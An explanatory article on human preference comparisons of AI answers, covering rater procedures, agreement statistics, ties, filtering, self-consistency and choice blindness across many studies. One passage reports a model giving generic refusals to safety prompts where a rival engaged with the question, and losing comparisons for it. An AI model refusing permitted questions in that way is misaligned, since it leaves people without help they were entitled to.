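# How reliable are human preference comparisons of AI answers, and why do reasoning and language tasks give different verdicts?

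## What is a human preference comparison?

In a human preference comparison, a person called a rater reads two AI answers to the same request and says which is better. The method suits open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable answers, because most of them have no answer key. Examples include requests for an explanation, a plan, a program or a story. Developers use raters' votes to rank language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to train new ones. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference.

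OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a typical human preference comparison. The post, dated 12 September, introduced o1-preview, an early version of a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, its existing general-purpose model. Human trainers read anonymized answers from both models to "challenging, open-ended prompts in a broad spectrum of domains" and voted for the one they preferred. They favoured o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics. They did not prefer it on some natural language tasks, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model does not suit every use.

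In mathematics, voters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o, which agrees with the exam results in the same post. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems at the first attempt and GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The post includes no similar outside check for the writing tasks.

OpenAI published the win rates as a chart, with text that gives the direction of each preference but no percentages. Two accounts from the time describe the chart similarly. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* that raters preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing". AI Sidequest's *OpenAI's new model is actually worse at writing* described o1 as a bit worse at writing and no better at editing. Neither gives a figure, so the words "not preferred" could describe a win rate of 48% or 30%.

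The post also omits most of what a reader would need to judge the result: the number of raters and prompts, how often raters agreed, whether trainers could declare a tie, and whether answer length was controlled for. Other developers have disclosed more. For example, *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, gives 800 samples and about 65 raters for each run of its human evaluation.

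### The procedure

The choice of prompts limits what a comparison can show. OpenAI picked difficult ones. Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, lets visitors type whatever they like, which brings in requests that people really have (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company NVIDIA drew prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and balanced them by topic, complexity or language. NVIDIA then had raters discard several kinds of request, including those for medical, legal or financial advice and any that called for more than 2,000 words. The dataset therefore offers little evidence on long documents.

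Next, each model writes an answer. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the rater sees only one of the answers each model might have written. When there are many models, the organiser must also decide which ones to pair. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and took two different ones for each prompt. Arena pairs models of similar strength more often, because the results of those contests are the most uncertain. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat platform where one of the two models is fixed and the system samples only the opponent, in a way that keeps the most popular models from taking up all the comparisons.

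The organiser then hides the models' names, since a model's reputation could sway the vote. Arena reveals them only after the user has voted. A chatbot may still state its own name or its maker's in the answer, so Chiang and colleagues use a keyword filter to remove such conversations.

A rater may also habitually favour the answer on the left, or the one that comes first. If the organiser shuffles the order, as Cohere did for *Command A*, this bias helps both models equally and cancels out over many votes. Wang and colleagues checked for it afterwards and found a mean rating of −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better).

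Organisers differ most in what they tell the raters. Arena sets no rubric. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of language models as judges, asked people to choose the better answer overall, considering helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues gave raters several pages of guidelines and had them score each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before comparing the two. Raters could check facts with a search engine but could not consult a chatbot. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of dialogue systems, asked which system the rater would be "more likely to come back and talk to". A rater could reasonably choose one system on that question and the other on accuracy, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows what the raters were asked.

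Finally, the rater votes and sometimes gives a reason. Wang and colleagues required one or two written sentences. The guidelines in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, required a voice recording of 20 to 35 seconds explaining why the rater chose one answer and rejected the other.

### Variants of the vote

The simplest preference comparison is a forced choice between answer A and answer B. Raters must pick one even when they see no difference, in which case they choose more or less at random. Many organisers therefore allow ties, but raters vary widely in how often they use them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which experts judged aesthetic quality, found tie rates ranging from 0% to 25.7% across raters. The experts who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that some of the pairs they marked as ties did differ in quality.

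A tie is also ambiguous, because raters may choose it for two excellent answers or two useless ones. Arena has a separate button for "both are bad", but *PARIKSHA* had none. Its raters were told to pick a winner whenever both answers were good, and to choose "both are equal" only if necessary, mainly when both answers were garbage or they could not analyse them. A tie in *PARIKSHA* should therefore usually mean that both answers were bad, while a tie on Arena may not.

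On other ballots, raters also mark how much better the winner is. *Command A* used five options with a tie in the middle. Wang and colleagues used six, from "much better" through "slightly better" on each side, with no middle option and a separate one for "neither response is valid". Recording strength is useful because a narrow win and a decisive one otherwise count the same, but the ratings also reflect raters' habits. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, verdicts clustered around "better" for one side or the other in the general, science and code parts, but near the middle in the multilingual part. They suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that the two companies that supplied the raters may have trained them differently, but the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

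The number of raters per item depends on budget and purpose. Using one rater per item lets the organiser cover more prompts for the same money, but nobody can then check whether a second person would have voted the same way. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, had this problem with PRISM, a dataset in which only one participant judges each conversation, so nobody can calculate how far participants agree on the same item. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per item, kept the three closest to one another and dropped the item if even those three differed widely. This gives cleaner training data but removes much of the disagreement that a reliability study would measure.

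Raters can also disagree with each other. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), in which people compared simulated questions from judges for realism, first recorded opposite votes as "disagree" and then counted them as ties in its main win rate. This is convenient, and the order of the models in that study hardly depended on how ties were counted. But it combines cases where raters see no difference with cases where they see a large difference and prefer opposite answers.

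Raters also differ in whether they wrote the prompt. An Arena user judges answers to their own request and knows what they wanted, while a hired rater usually has to guess. *Trust or Escalate* gave each of 600 Arena items to three to five raters recruited through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. The 21 raters had a bachelor's degree and had passed a qualification test, and they could skip an item if they had no idea how to judge it. Such raters are probably more careful than a passing visitor, and several of them can judge the same item, but they can't be sure what the person who typed a prompt like "make this sound better" wanted.

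### Why compare rather than score?

An alternative to comparing answers is to show raters one answer at a time and ask them to score it out of five. For the scores to mean anything, each rater has to apply the same standard from the first item to the last, and all raters have to share it. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* argues that choosing the better of two dialogues is easier because the rater only has to judge those two, without keeping a standard consistent across the whole set. Chiang and colleagues give a similar reason for Arena's design. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, too many people to teach a single marking scheme.

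In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts applied very different standards when they rated items from 1 to 5. The average rating ranged from 2.30 for one expert to 3.65 for another, and the share of ratings at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings were more alike when they were based on pairwise judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reached the same conclusion with eight participants who judged image captions. For a fair test, the study converted each person's ratings into the comparisons they implied. Direct comparison still produced higher agreement, and it was faster.

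Results for translation are more mixed. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested side-by-side judging against a standard method in which annotators mark the errors in one translation at a time. Side-by-side judging produced higher agreement on the two best systems in both language pairs. For other pairings of systems, the method with higher agreement depended on the languages. None of these three studies covers long answers in mathematics or code, so the case for comparison there relies more on the general argument than on direct tests.

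A preference comparison shows which of two answers a judge prefers, but not how good either one is. A model can win every vote against a poor opponent and still be poor. *Command A* reports a case where scoring models separately and comparing them head-to-head gave opposite rankings, although the judges were language models, not people. Scored alone, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe answers 80.0% of the time and Command A 70.4%. In head-to-head comparisons on safety, Claude won only 26.4% of the time against Command A. The ranking reversed because the higher-quality answer won when both were equally safe, and Claude often gave a generic refusal where Command A engaged with the question.

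For many purposes, people need only a ranking. Arena turns its votes into one with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model a score and calculates its chance of beating another from the difference between their scores. Developers also use votes for training. They first fit a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjust a language model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Wang and colleagues built their dataset of 40,476 items for it. Flaws in the votes matter more in training, because a voting habit that would only distort a ranking can shape how the next model writes once a reward model has learned it.

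### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how often a comparison gives the same verdict when the same rater repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is how well the verdict tracks the quality it is supposed to measure, such as correctness or usefulness. Raters can agree on every verdict even when the verdicts don't track that quality at all.

Suppose a user asks what £1,000 becomes after three years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. One answer has a heading, a short explanation of interest and a neat table, and gives £1,150. The other is a single line, £1,157.63. Twenty raters who do not check the sum all choose the first answer, and they all choose it again a month later. Their verdict is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of correctness, because the first answer adds £50 each year instead of compounding the interest. The verdict might still be a valid measure of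 something else, such as which answer looks more helpful at a glance, so any claim that a comparison is valid must specify what it measures.

More raters would not have corrected that verdict, because twenty thousand people who didn't work out the sum would only have made the wrong result more precise. OpenAI's comparison comes without an agreement figure, so readers can't tell how stable the trainers' votes were. It also comes without the instructions, so it is unclear what quality the votes were meant to measure.

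### Reasoning-heavy and language-centred tasks

OpenAI's result differs roughly by whether a task centres on reasoning or language. People can largely check the answer to a reasoning-heavy task, such as mathematics, coding or data analysis, for correctness. They judge a language-centred task, such as creative writing or editing, mostly on wording, tone and effect on the reader. Developers already treat the two differently in training. Wang and colleagues note that a program can automatically reward a model for a right answer in mathematics or competitive programming, whereas the pace or creativity of a story is hard to verify and still needs human feedback.

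Many prompts belong to both kinds. Wang and colleagues asked their raters of code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an accepted style, which are matters of readability as much as function. A request to analyse sales figures and write up the findings for a board needs correct sums and prose that busy people will read. An editor who smooths a sentence in a contract can change what it obliges someone to do, which a lawyer could identify as an error. When an organiser files such prompts under one heading, like "data analysis" or "editing", the win rate for that heading mixes judgements of correctness and prose, and usually nobody has measured the proportions.

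## How often do raters agree with one another?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers usually pick the same winner 60% to 80% of the time. Random picks would match 50% of the time, so the votes do carry information. Individual studies report agreement rates from 44% to 90%. Some of that spread comes from differences in the raters and the answers they saw, and the rest comes from which statistic the researchers chose, how they counted ties and which votes they left out.

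### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = items on which two raters give the same verdict ÷ items that both judged

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives this formula for checking a language model's verdicts against a person's, but it also works for two people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses a version for larger groups, the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. This version suits the paper's controlled test, in which each rater judged a random selection. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions.

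An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would agree by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, the researchers and their hired raters chose the best of several texts. They made the same choice 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries. Both rates are below the 50% expected from random choices between two texts, but chance agreement falls as the number of options rises. With four texts, for instance, random picks would match only 25% of the time.

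Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, they will both choose it by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both choose the second in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. An observed agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.46, which means their agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

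The correction for chance agreement is larger when one model wins most of the time. If two raters each vote for model A in 90% of comparisons, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

In the best-known check on Arena's votes, much of the agreement between users and experts could have arisen because one model won most of the battles. Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles from each of two match-ups, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had graduate students judge them again as experts. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Site users and experts agreed 72.8% to 83.1% of the time, but both groupsictured GPT-4-Turbo as the winner in between 76% and 89% of the battles. People who voted for it at those rates without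 reading anything would agree roughly 67% to 75% of the time, if every vote counts as a win or a loss. Users and experts agreed more often than that in most of the comparisons, though by much less than the raw figures suggest.

### Statistics for scales and larger groups

Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. That makes little sense when raters also say how much better the winner is, so researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones. The usual version squares the distance between the two votes:

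weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance observed ÷ average squared distance expected by chance)

Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to +3, where the sign shows which answer won. Votes of +2 and +3 are one point apart and have a penalty of 1, while votes of −3 and +3 are six points apart and have a penalty of 36. Votes of −1 and +1 have a penalty of 4, and so do votes of +1 and +3, although only the first pair of raters disagreed about the winner. A high weighted kappa therefore doesn't show how often raters picked the same winner.

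Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters, even if each judged only some of the items, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two verdicts. For a two-way choice with balanced votes and plenty of data, alpha and kappa both equal about twice the agreement rate minus one, so an alpha of 0.07 corresponds to an agreement rate of about (1 + 0.07) ÷ 2, or 53.5%.

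Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, published both the raw agreement rate and alpha for one set of votes. They asked 288 people recruited through Prolific which of two AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Pairs of raters agreed 56.0% of the time, which converts to an alpha of 0.12, close to the published 0.118.

The same votes can produce different agreement scores, depending on the distance assigned between the options. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), caregivers and experts compared AI replies to simulated dementia patients. Three raters judged each of 400 pairs and could choose a tie. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.52, with "tie" against "A is better" counted as a full disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59, with a tie placed halfway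 between the two possible winners and therefore counted as a smaller disagreement with either.

### Agreement figures since 2020

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported a figure that later work often repeats: hired raters agreed with one another 72% to 73% of the time on which of two summaries was better. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, plus or minus four points, so the raters were about as consistent as the researchers who wrote their instructions. To get this consistency, OpenAI trained the raters on shared examples, kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

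Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported similar agreement on a much wider range of requests. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test given to the first, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, so there was no particular reason to expect it to select people who would agree on everything else.

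*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure of about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which the paper calls poor. Anthropic chose the workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, expecting good writers to be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement.

Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. Agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. A rater who gives one overall verdict has to decide how much each quality counts, and two people can weigh them differently even when they see the same strengths and faults.

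More recent figures are no more uniform. *HREF* (2024) used 16 native English speakers with degrees, who had each got at least nine of ten easy test comparisons right. Their agreement was 67.0% overall and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories of task. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese, and any two of the students agreed between 76.7% and 80.0% of the time. The paper puts the usual range in earlier work at 60% to 75%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers gave identical verdicts on AI-written research proposals only 44.0% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual votes behind two public datasets and found low weighted kappas, 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.

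| Source | Year | Raters | Type of vote | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Trained contractors; researchers | Indifferent votes excluded | Contractors 72–73%; researchers 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Screened contractors; a second, unscreened group | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 72.6%; 77.3% |
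| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Crowdworkers against researchers | Choice of two | About 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Crowdworkers | One overall question, or two separate ones | 61.65% overall; 69.00% helpfulness; 66.53% safety |
| Chiang and colleagues | 2024 | Arena users against experts; experts against each other | Site offers ties | 72.8–83.1%; 79.4% and 89.8% |
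| *HREF* | 2024 | 16 screened Prolific raters | Comparison of two | 67.0% (59.5–74.3% by task) |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 2025 | 3 to 5 per item, unfiltered | Difference between separate scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | 2025 | 4 per item, unfiltered | Ties allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 3 per item after filtering | Six-point scale, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
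| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | 3 PhD students | Ties allowed | 76.7–80.0% |
| Song and colleagues | 2026 | Caregivers and experts | Ties allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.52; alpha 0.59 |
| Bamberger and colleagues | 2026 | 288 Prolific raters | Forced choice | 56.0%; alpha 0.118 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2026 | 2 language-technology researchers | Ties count as a verdict | 44.0% |

The table shows no clear trend over time. It is also a poor basis for ranking the groups of raters, because the studies differ in too many ways. One of the most important differences is how far apart the two answers being compared were in quality.

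Raters tend to agree less when the two answers are similar, and OpenAI's summarization study shows this most directly. Its researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. (After discussing the cases with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.) Song and colleagues found a similar gap. Their raters reached a kappa of 0.78 when the new model was compared with a small, untrained one, and 0.43 when it was compared with GPT-5.4, a much closer rival. The arguments about plastics all came from a single system, which may be one reason agreement on them was so low.

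In OpenAI's test of o1-preview, for example, if the model's mathematics answers were far better than GPT-4o's but its writing was about as good, trainers would agree more often on mathematics even if they were equally good at judging both. Higher agreement on a reasoning-heavy task therefore does not by itself show that such tasks are easier to judge.

### The effect of ties

The same votes can give different agreement rates, all of them correct, depending on how ties are counted. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers. On 60 pairs both name a winner, choosing the same one 45 times and opposite ones 15 times. On 30 pairs only one rater declares a tie, and on the last 10 both do. Dropping every pair with a tie gives 45 out of 60, or 75%. Treating a tie as a third verdict gives 55 out of 100, or 55%. Adding half credit for the 30 pairs where only one rater declares a tie gives 70%.

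In Ma and colleagues, the two researchers gave the same verdict in 44.0% of cases. In another 46.0%, one declared a tie and the other named a winner, and in the remaining 10.0% they preferred opposite proposals. If they had dropped every case with a tie, agreement could have been as high as 81% (44 out of 54, assuming none of the matching verdicts were ties). They mostly differed over whether a gap was big enough to mention, but a reader who saw only the 44.0% might conclude that they had nearly opposite tastes.

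Leaving ties out usually raises agreement because it removes the close calls. This is reasonable for measuring whether people contradict each other, but misleading if the figure is used as the reliability of every vote, since raters face close calls when they compare two good models. OpenAI's 2020 figures leave out comparisons in which someone was indifferent. Jin and colleagues' figures of 76.7% to 80.0% come from raters who could declare a tie, so the gap between the two studies may be larger than it looks.

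When raters must choose one of the two answers, two who see no difference and guess will agree half the time, which pulls the agreement rate towards 50% and kappa towards zero.

### The effect of filtering

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, more than twice the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found for HelpSteer2. But Wang's team calculated its figure after keeping only the three closest votes on each item and dropping items where those three were still spread over more than two points. They attribute the high figure partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

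By a rough calculation, the filter alone guarantees a weighted kappa of at least about 0.65, if the distances are those between the scores themselves. The most scattered votes it allows are a set like +1, +1 and +3, with an average squared distance of about 2.7. The overall preferences in the dataset have a standard deviation of 1.95, so two votes picked at random from different items would have an average squared distance of about 7.6. Even if every item were as scattered as the filter allows, these two figures would give a kappa of about 0.65. The real votes did better than this minimum, so some of the agreement comes from the raters. Still, 0.890 measures agreement only among the votes that remained after filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often a new pair of raters would agree on a new prompt.

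HelpSteer2 has two published agreement figures, and they are even further apart. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for its preference data, which went through the same kind of filtering. Zhang and colleagues report 0.389 for all the annotations, including those left out of the published version. Filtering may explain some of the gap, but the raters also answered different questions. They compared two answers directly for the higher figure, whereas for the lower one they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and the researchers subtracted one score from the other. If a rater is a little harsh on one answer and a little generous to the other, both errors shift that difference in the same direction. We can't tell from these two figures alone how much of the gap comes from the filtering and how much from the question.

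MultiPref avoids this complication because its raters compared the answers directly and nobody filtered their votes. Its kappa is even lower, at 0.268. In 39% of its roughly 10,000 pairs, raters disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference, compared with 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2.

In HelpSteer3, measured agreement was almost the same for reasoning tasks as for general prompts. Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. The filter alone could explain this similarity, because a part of the dataset where raters disagreed more would lose more items and could still end up with the same kappa. The raters' backgrounds also differed, since those who judged code had worked as software engineers and those who judged science had relevant degrees.

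The multilingual part had a lower kappa, 0.857, but its raters may not have disagreed more. Their votes clustered near the middle of the scale, so less disagreement was expected by chance, and the same amount of actual disagreement lowers kappa more. Without the chance correction, the average squared distance between two raters was about 0.83 in the multilingual part and 0.87 in the general part.

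A filter that raises agreement doesn't always produce better data. OpenAI's summarization team tried leaving out low-confidence votes and, in a separate test, the raters who agreed least with others. Neither change improved the reward model trained on the votes. The low-confidence votes were less useful than the others, but the model did better with them than without them.

### What agreement implies about mistakes

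Some readers will want to turn an agreement rate into an error rate. This is possible if all disagreement is random error. Suppose that every pair contains one better answer and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability p × p, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

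Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

For 73% agreement, the square root of 0.46 is 0.68 and p, the share of items each rater gets right, is 84%. Raters who disagree on more than a quarter of items could therefore each be right on about five out of six. Anthropic's 63% agreement implies raters who are right about 75% of the time, and the 56.0% agreement on the arguments about plastics implies 67%.

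Under the same assumption, a reward model that always picked the better answer would match an individual rater's vote only 84% of the time, because the rater would be wrong in the other 16% of cases. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the votes of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6%, which leaves some room for improvement.

OpenAI's 2020 study allows a rough test of the assumption. When the researchers took the majority verdict of three raters on the same comparison, agreement between raters and researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This is close to the rise to about 78% that the formula predicts if everyone makes independent errors at the same rate. If the comparisons had been a mixture of obvious cases and cases where raters chose at random, a majority vote would not have raised agreement, because the majority of three random verdicts is also random.

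However, the calculation relies on assumptions that often fail, such as that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin tosses, raters agree 75% of the time and are right 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. For equally skilled raters, the formula gives the highest average accuracy consistent with the agreement rate, so the true figure may be well below it.

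It also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Raters who share a weakness, like the twenty who did not check the interest sum, agree more often because of it. Nor can the agreement rate tell us whether raters are usually right or usually wrong, since they would agree 73% of the time whether each was right 84% of the time or only 16%.

Above all, the calculation assumes that one answer is better than the other. This is often reasonable for a sum or a program, but it may not be for two good poems. If neither poem is better, p is the share of people who prefer the more popular one, not a measure of accuracy. An agreement rate of 73% is equally consistent with everyone erring on 16% of pairs and with 16% of people sincerely preferring the less popular poem.

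## Is disagreement error, instability or taste?

When 16% of raters vote for the less popular of two poems, some may have misread it, some may have voted on a whim and some may simply like it more. An error means the rater missed something that would have changed the vote, such as a wrong sum. Instability means the same rater would vote differently on another day, given the same answers and instructions. A difference of taste means two raters would each repeat their votes but want different things, such as a short reply and a thorough one. All three can produce the same agreement rate, so separating them requires other evidence.

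### Telling them apart

An organiser can test whether disagreement comes from error by showing raters what they missed and letting them vote again. Agreement among OpenAI's researchers rose to 95% after discussion, which suggests that they had disagreed mostly because they overlooked things, although some may have given way to a confident colleague.

To test for instability, the organiser has the same rater judge the same pair twice. The result is most useful next to the agreement rate between different raters. Suppose each rater has some probability p of voting for the first answer in a given pair, and every vote is independent. Then, for that pair:

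average self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × variance of p across raters

The gap between how often raters agree with their own earlier votes and how often they agree with other raters measures lasting disagreement. If everyone has the same p, the variance is zero and the two rates are equal. If half the raters always vote for the first answer and half always vote for the second, self-agreement is 100% and agreement between raters is 50%.

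Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that people agreed with themselves more than with each other. Eight people rated how similar two AI answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and later saw a few of the pairs again in reversed order. All their repeat ratings fell within one point of the originals, whereas two different people were that close only 78% to 84% of the time. The repeats could come as few as 12 items later, so people may have remembered their first ratings. Similarity ratings may also be steadier than preferences.

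Lasting disagreement can come from different interpretations or mistaken beliefs as well as taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters can be consistent, yet a clearer instruction might end their disagreement. A rater with a mistaken belief will also repeat the same error. A retest can rule out instability, but the organiser still has to check the facts and ask raters how they understood the question.

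Some disagreement is only about when to declare a tie, as was most of the disagreement between the two researchers in Ma and colleagues' study. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a named winner.

One shortcut for separating error from real disagreement needs no repeat votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for items where at least two raters dissented from the majority, since two careless votes are less likely than one. The rule is weak on its own, because five raters who each pick the better answer 84% of the time would split three to two on about 18% of pairs even if their tastes didn't differ.

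### Do raters agree with themselves?

Few researchers have asked people to repeat their comparisons of AI answers. The clearest retest comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026). Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

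| First verdict | Same answer preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Raters agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, which is no higher than many of the agreement rates between different raters. This rate would be expected if each rater preferred one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even raters who had called an answer "much better" did not choose it again about a quarter of the time.

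The sample is small, though. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because the 75 votes came from only ten people. The 15-point difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be chance. The ballot also offered "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be switches to a tie rather than reversals.

The 68% figure can't be typical of all comparisons either. By the formula above, raters who vote independently can't, on average, agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so they would presumably have repeated their own votes at least that often. The October pairs may have been unusually hard, because the same model wrote both answers. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no second rater voted on the same pairs, and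 we can't tell how much of the disagreement would have lasted.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, contains an accidental retest. Its annotators predicted which answers the people in a set of conversations had preferred. One annotator was the person in one of those conversations. Weeks after making the original choices, this annotator predicted 60.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 63.6% for six other people's conversations. This is a single case, but it fits the October result.

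Larger retests cover other kinds of judgement. Ghafouri's team looked in PRISM for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once on a 100-point scale. Of 683 such pairs of scores, 136 (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points. That share is hard to reconcile with two other figures in the paper, an average gap of 23.7 points across all the pairs and a median rater who had gaps of at least 15 points in 56.4% of pairs. The analysis supports the claim that people contradict themselves, but its estimate of how often they do so is less reliable.

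In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", in which the rater had no real preference and answered because the task required it. They classed 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. These shares describe only cases picked for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, which helps explain why they classed every greeting as a non-attitude.

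Studies of moral choices suggest that stability depends heavily on the question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated six scenarios within a long series. More than 99% of responses agreed across participants on the scenarios meant to be uncontroversial, while individuals' stability on the controversial ones ranged from 50% to 100%. If the same is true of comparing AI answers, a rater who judges a plainly wrong program consistently may still change their choice between two decent poems.

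Two sessions are too few to tell whether someone who changed their vote has changed their mind for good. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a better design for this, repeating six choices about which patient should receive a kidney over five sessions and shuffling the order each time. With five sessions, researchers can tell a person who switches once and keeps the new choice from one who keeps switching back and forth.

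### Choice blindness

Raters may not notice when someone changes their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After half of the choices, they were asked to write a reason on a new page, which showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

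Wu takes the result as a sign that raters form their preferences during the task, influenced by how the choice is presented, rather than reporting stable ones. If so, a vote might reflect the page layout more than the answers. But the inference has several gaps.

Participants who said nothing may still have noticed. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have kept quiet because they blamed a fault in the website or just wanted to finish.

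A rater can also forget a choice that they made for a good reason. The written justifications are the best evidence here:

| What the justification matched | Number of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The swapped answer on the page | 42 (21.0%) |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 (35.5%) |
| The participant reported the swap | 18 (9.0%) |

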